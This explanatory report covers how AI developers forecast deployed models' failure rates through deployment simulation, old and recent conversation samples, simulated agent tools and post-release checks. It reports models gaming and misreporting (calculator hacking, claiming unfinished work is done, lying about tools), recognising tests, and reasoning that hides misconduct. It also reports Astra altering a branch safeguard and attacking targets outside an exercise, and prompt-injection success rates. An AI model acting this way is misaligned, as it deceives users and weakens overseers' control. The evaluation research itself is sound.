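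OpenAI's later reports suggest that the setting has become more realistic. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still called the method experimental and said some estimates were significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that when GPT-5.5 answered its own past conversations in the simulation, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for the honesty failures and similar misconduct. Most of the errors for forbidden content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of the others were not.

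Those figures measure only the effect of the setting. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since April that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic, so the GPT-5.4 study is still the best test of a complete forecast. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels out any remaining bias that affects both equally but not bias that affects only the new model.

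### Does the model notice the test?

A test can also give unrealistic results if the model recognizes it and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It recognized the conventional tests by details such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

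GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a safety test. It did so in 0.007% of simulated replies and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% in a group of conventional tests for scheming. Awareness of being tested therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's good behavior in the simulation, unless it recognized the test without writing that down.

The match may be weaker for newer models and for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of coding work inside the company. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the original work. Several models had done the original work, so the gap could reflect differences between models as well as flaws in the simulation.

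### Forecasts from conversations two to three years old

WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024, allows a test over a much longer gap. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of its conversations, had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates of the new replies with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues report a similar analysis with three of those models. Their averages differ somewhat, which Sheahan and Carroll attribute to their own additional models.

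| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Average error for honesty failures and similar misconduct | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| The same, if the grader can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Across all the failures they tracked, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when drawn from WildChat and 1.75 when drawn from recent ChatGPT conversations. Recent conversations gave clearly better forecasts, but the difference is surprisingly small given how old and unrepresentative WildChat is. Part of the error in both cases presumably comes from the setting, which newer conversations would not fix.

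Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. According to Sheahan and Carroll, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to determine whether a new model is slightly safer than the last. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

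Conversations that predate a model can still expose new faults in it. GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat messages at about the same rate as in real use, although people wrote those messages more than a year before the model existed. Many ordinary questions involve arithmetic, and the model can handle them dishonestly whether or not they are recent.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also appear in a ranking made with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misconduct. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll had no private traffic from the other companies to check their ranking against, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They suggest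 that both methods may mostly detect common faults, such as agreeing to too much, rather than rare and dangerous behavior.

### Why six kinds of failure were harder to predict

Sheahan and Carroll identified six failures as the most relevant to agents: claiming unfinished work is done, promising to work in the background, inventing facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking, and concealing uncertainty. They report that forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other failures.

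The six failures were off by a factor of at most about 4.5 on average, not 37. They belong to a group of eight forecasts with an average error of 3.6 times, and the other two can't have had an error below 1, which would be a perfect forecast. The figure of 37 must come from a different calculation, which Sheahan and Carroll don't define. A few cases with a rate near zero might have produced it, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large ratio.

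Forecasts for the six failures also scored significantly worse on the second measure, which uses the likelihood of the real counts under each forecast. But that measure gives more weight to common failures, and four of the six are among the most common in the study. For example, GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done about 70 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, so the same relative error would worsen the score about 70 times as much. The six failures are probably harder to predict from WildChat, but it is unclear how much harder.

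The age of the conversations does not explain the forecast errors well by itself. If it were the main cause, forecasts of harassment and violence should have been poor too, but they held up fairly well. Age could still matter indirectly, because people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out a long task.

Sheahan and Carroll favor the explanation that WildChat contains too few such tasks. A model can't falsely claim to have finished a task that nobody gave it, and most WildChat conversations are very short. This explanation fits failures such as promising background work. It fits calculator hacking less well, because there the setting mattered more than the conversations. WildChat conversations reproduced the behavior in GPT-5.1, while a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on recent ChatGPT conversations was off by a factor of 21.

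Grading may account for some of the rest. A grader can tell an invented fact from an honest mistake only if the model's reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 report that its grader is less precise for invented facts, and in its GPT-5.5 report that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms. Without those details, a grader may mark something as invented when the model was only repeating what the user had told it. WildChat's publishers removed personal details by a different process, so the number of false alarms may differ between WildChat and OpenAI's conversations.

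In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Difficult grading could therefore explain much of the error for that failure but little of it for others. OpenAI could separate the effect of the conversations' age from other explanations by selecting recent ChatGPT conversations that are as short and simple as WildChat's and grading both sets the same way. If forecasts from the recent conversations were just as inaccurate for the six failures, age would not be the cause.

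Missing tasks are the most plausible main cause of the error, and grading problems add to it for invented facts and concealed uncertainty. Agents are prone to all six failures, but Sheahan and Carroll measured the real rates in ChatGPT, where agent work is much rarer than in Codex. Their results therefore don't show how far off a WildChat forecast would be for a coding agent.

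## How can safety tests keep up with changing use?

The most direct way to update a safety test is to replace its old prompts with recent ones. A company with its own chat app can sample recent conversations before each release and have the new model answer them, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. The company still has to decide how far back the sample should go.

### Last week or the past six months?

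A long sampling period evens out the effects of holidays, deadlines and news events, while a short, recent one is closer to what people will ask when the new model comes out. ChatGPT's failure rates shifted from week to week even under the same model, so a sample can go out of date between two releases.

Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies in December, 12 in January, 20 in February and 24 in March, because a task that provokes it is becoming more common. A developer who pools the four months would forecast 16.5 for April, and one who uses only March would forecast 24. If the April rate turns out to be 26, the March-only forecast is much closer. But if March was unusual and the rate drops back to 12, the pooled forecast is closer.

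Williams and colleagues favor the newest conversations, but they did not repeat their forecasts using only conversations from the latest weeks, so the size of the gain from newer data is unknown.

A sample of recent conversations won't include seasonal changes that haven't begun. For example, a sample from late March 2026 would have missed the surge in tax questions on April 14. Adding some conversations from the previous April would cover it, but would also include some outdated requests.

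A more serious objection is that a new sample covers only the use that the company is allowed to study, and changes in privacy rules can alter which use that includes, as Williams and colleagues note. If more people with sensitive work opt out, newer samples will be less representative.

### A stand-in for the agent's tools

Researchers can replay a chat with little more than its text, but an agent acts on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Suppose researchers want to test how a new model would handle the museum programmer's request to fix her confirmation emails. The model may need to read the code, run the tests and look at the mail service's records. But the code has changed since she made the request, and an untested model with access to the real mail service could send hundreds of visitors the wrong time.

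Williams and colleagues get around this by having a second model play the part of the tools. Whenever the new model issues a command, the second model writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. It has four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model repeats a command from the recording, the simulator can return the recorded result. That includes failures such as a dropped connection, which often lead agents to misbehave.
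- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on an isolated copy, so the museum's tests would really pass or fail.
- **Past tool results from other sessions.** These show the simulator what, for example, a mail service's records usually look like.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change them.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 wrote a new final turn for each session. A judge model then saw the real and simulated endings in random order and was asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would produce.

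That result is impressive, but the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and a different judge might notice other flaws. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. The recording is least helpful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is often when its behavior matters most.

A convincing transcript doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate either. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions, its rates of misbehavior were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is good evidence for the simulated setting, but it doesn't test whether the method can forecast a new model's rates.

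OpenAI used a later version before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 tasks from OpenAI staff. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only code from the project's main branch to go live, so that it could let an emergency change through.

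The judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. OpenAI had switched to a newer judge, so this figure doesn't show that the simulation had become worse. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's did, which could have made Astra's results look better than they should. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI considers the results more informative about use in its own offices than about use by customers, whose work differs.

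Less realistic simulations can also be useful. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with imitation tools that return invented but correctly formatted replies. A batch of 100 simulated sessions takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls before they affected customers. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and the imitation tools needed continual updates to match the real ones.

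### What outsiders learned from Claude's records

Both methods depend on private records, so outside researchers must rely on what the company reports. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three groups ask their own questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The Stanford and Oxford groups studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code.

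Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure. Each group wrote its questions, tried them on WildChat, revised them and submitted them for legal and privacy review. Anthropic then ran the questions through Clio on its own servers, and its staff checked every resulting category by hand before sharing the totals.

Anthropic could object to a publication only on the grounds that it violated user privacy, helped people who break Anthropic's rules, revealed confidential information or was inaccurate, so it could not block a result just for being unflattering. It edited or removed 2–3% of the categories in each study, mostly because they described how users had evaded Claude's safeguards. Withholding those descriptions is reasonable, but outsiders would need them to write up-to-date tests of the safeguards.

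Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. The partnerships began in February, and when Anthropic published its account in August, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up. A developer can release a model and replace it in that time, so this procedure is better suited to studying how use changes than to checking a release.

The pilot also shared a problem with outdated safety tests, because its questions were developed on conversations unlike the ones it studied. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over weeks of trials on Claude conversations, but the outsiders couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They could practice only on WildChat, which is more casual and creative than Claude traffic, and some of their questions then produced misleading categories. These mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read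 the Claude conversations.

A question's wording can cause similar trouble even when use hasn't changed. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had distorted the categories. It advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable" and strongly warns against using the categories to measure how often a harm occurs.

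The results can still help people design tests by showing which kinds of work to include and roughly in what proportions. They can't supply the prompts, and they will probably become less detailed. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. The specialists failed, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per category. This will protect privacy better but hide new and unusual uses until they become common.

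### Public recordings of agents

Outsiders who need full transcripts can turn to public collections of agent sessions. SWE-chat keeps growing, but it includes only programmers who install a recording tool. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by collecting records that are already public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its 635,886 agent sessions come from 40,565 projects and date from May 2025 to September 2026. They include failed sessions, which SWE-chat tends to miss.

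AgentLogs is large and recent, but one product, GitHub's own Copilot agent, did nearly all the work in it, always on public code. Sessions in the collection fell from about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 to about 840 in September. Anyone who used AgentLogs to track agent use in general would therefore have seen a decline, even though the number of people using OpenAI's agents rose sharply over the summer.

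A recorded session is also hard to turn into a test that another agent can run. *SWE-Together* (2026) describes an attempt to convert 11,260 public sessions into tasks with working code and a way to check the result. Only 109, or about 1%, passed every filter. These are useful for comparing agents, but they over-represent tidy tasks with a clear right answer.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off real SWE-chat sessions partway through instead of rebuilding the whole task. One model then continued as the agent while another played both the user and the tools. A judge compared each transcript with genuine ones and chose the more realistic. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time and their genuine originals 43%, but scenarios written from scratch only 29%.

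The comparison used only ten original sessions, and the model that simulated the tools had no access to the real code. Still, the comparison suggests that outsiders can build fairly realistic agent tests without a company's private records. Because Lim and Neo steered each session toward a chosen temptation, the method can show what an agent might do but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

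Developers could make public collections more useful with little loss of privacy. Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers check forecasts from open datasets, collected with users' consent, against their private traffic and publish the errors, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Outsiders would then know which failures they can predict from a public collection. For coding agents, only companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub have the private data needed for this check.

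### Checking the forecast after release

A developer can learn how good any forecast was only by measuring the released model in the same way. Williams and colleagues chose their graders and measurement period in advance. They measured from the seventh to the twenty-first day after GPT-5.4's release, which avoided the unusual first week but ended before most people could have formed new habits. To follow changes in use, a developer has to repeat the measurement for as long as the model is in service.

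Such checks now seem practical for agents. OpenAI monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, including by customers, so in principle it could compare forecasts with real rates for the work its ChatGPT study left out. Nubank uses simulation to choose which changes to try, and results with real customers to decide which to keep.

Measurement after release comes too late for the first people harmed. It can lead to a quick fix and improve the next forecast, but it can't recover leaked data. Releasing a model to a small share of users first would limit the damage, although that group may not include the people whose requests cause the harm.

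The comparison also can't reveal failures that the grader misses both times. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct, so this problem may be growing. Developers therefore also need evidence that doesn't come from the grader, such as user complaints and checks by people.

### What earlier conversations can't contain

Even an up-to-date sample can leave out what people will do with a more capable model, because people rarely ask for something they know the current model can't do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was suddenly more capable in at least one field. OpenAI rated it as its first model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

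The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. According to OpenAI's report on the model, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it might have acted differently in a real one. But a sample of earlier office work would be very unlikely to reveal this behavior.

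Severe failures can also be too rare to show up in a test sample but still happen many times a day. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, so a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen more than 250 times a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest testing risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the measured failure rate. Suppose a failure occurs in one in ten million conversations, and a filter marks the riskiest 1% of conversations, which include every case of it. The failure rate among marked conversations is then one in 100,000. A developer would need to test about 300,000 marked conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 30 million chosen at random. Dividing the rate among marked conversations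 by 100 gives the overall rate. The method fails if the filter misses the dangerous conversations, as it may when the danger is new.

Deliberate misuse is a different problem because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports a Gray Swan test of whether hidden instructions could make an agent do something harmful. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. A developer can learn little about this risk from the share of attacks in last month's traffic, since a determined attacker may need only one success. Old traffic also contains attacks that people designed for the old model.

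### Fixed tests beside fresh ones

Replacing the sample makes it harder to compare models over time. In this invented example, a developer has tested two models on conversations from two different years:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | 2025 conversations | 2026 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 18 |
| Newer model | 6 | 12 |

If the developer had tested each model only on conversations from its own year, it would have seen the failure rate rise from 10 to 12. But the newer model fails 40% less often on the first sample and a third less often on the second. The rate rose because people's requests changed. Users still experience the higher rate, so the developer needs to know both that the model improved and that failures became more common.

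For a single release, a company can compare the old and new models by running both on the same fresh sample, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol. Comparisons over several years are harder because companies retire old models and change their graders. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier reports are generally not comparable with those in its latest ones. Keeping a core set of prompts and their grading rules unchanged gives a longer record and can show when a new model does worse on something that earlier models handled well.

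The core tests will eventually need replacing. OpenAI has dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models pass them almost every time. A fixed set of attacks can also favor newer models. OpenAI built one set from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models did worse on it. Before retiring a test, a developer can run it and its replacement on the same few models, so that the two records overlap.

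Stress tests should be run alongside the fixed core and the fresh sample because they can cover rare disasters, determined attackers and abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI describes deployment simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for" such tests. The argument for using all three is based more on each method missing different problems than on experiments showing that the combination leads to better release decisions.

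A mixed set of tests costs more to run, and its results can conflict. Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol in simulated office work, yet it attacked outside targets in some of the security exercises. Averaging such results into one score would let good behavior in thousands of routine tasks hide a rare but severe danger. A developer can avoid this by reporting the results separately and deciding before the tests which results would delay the release.
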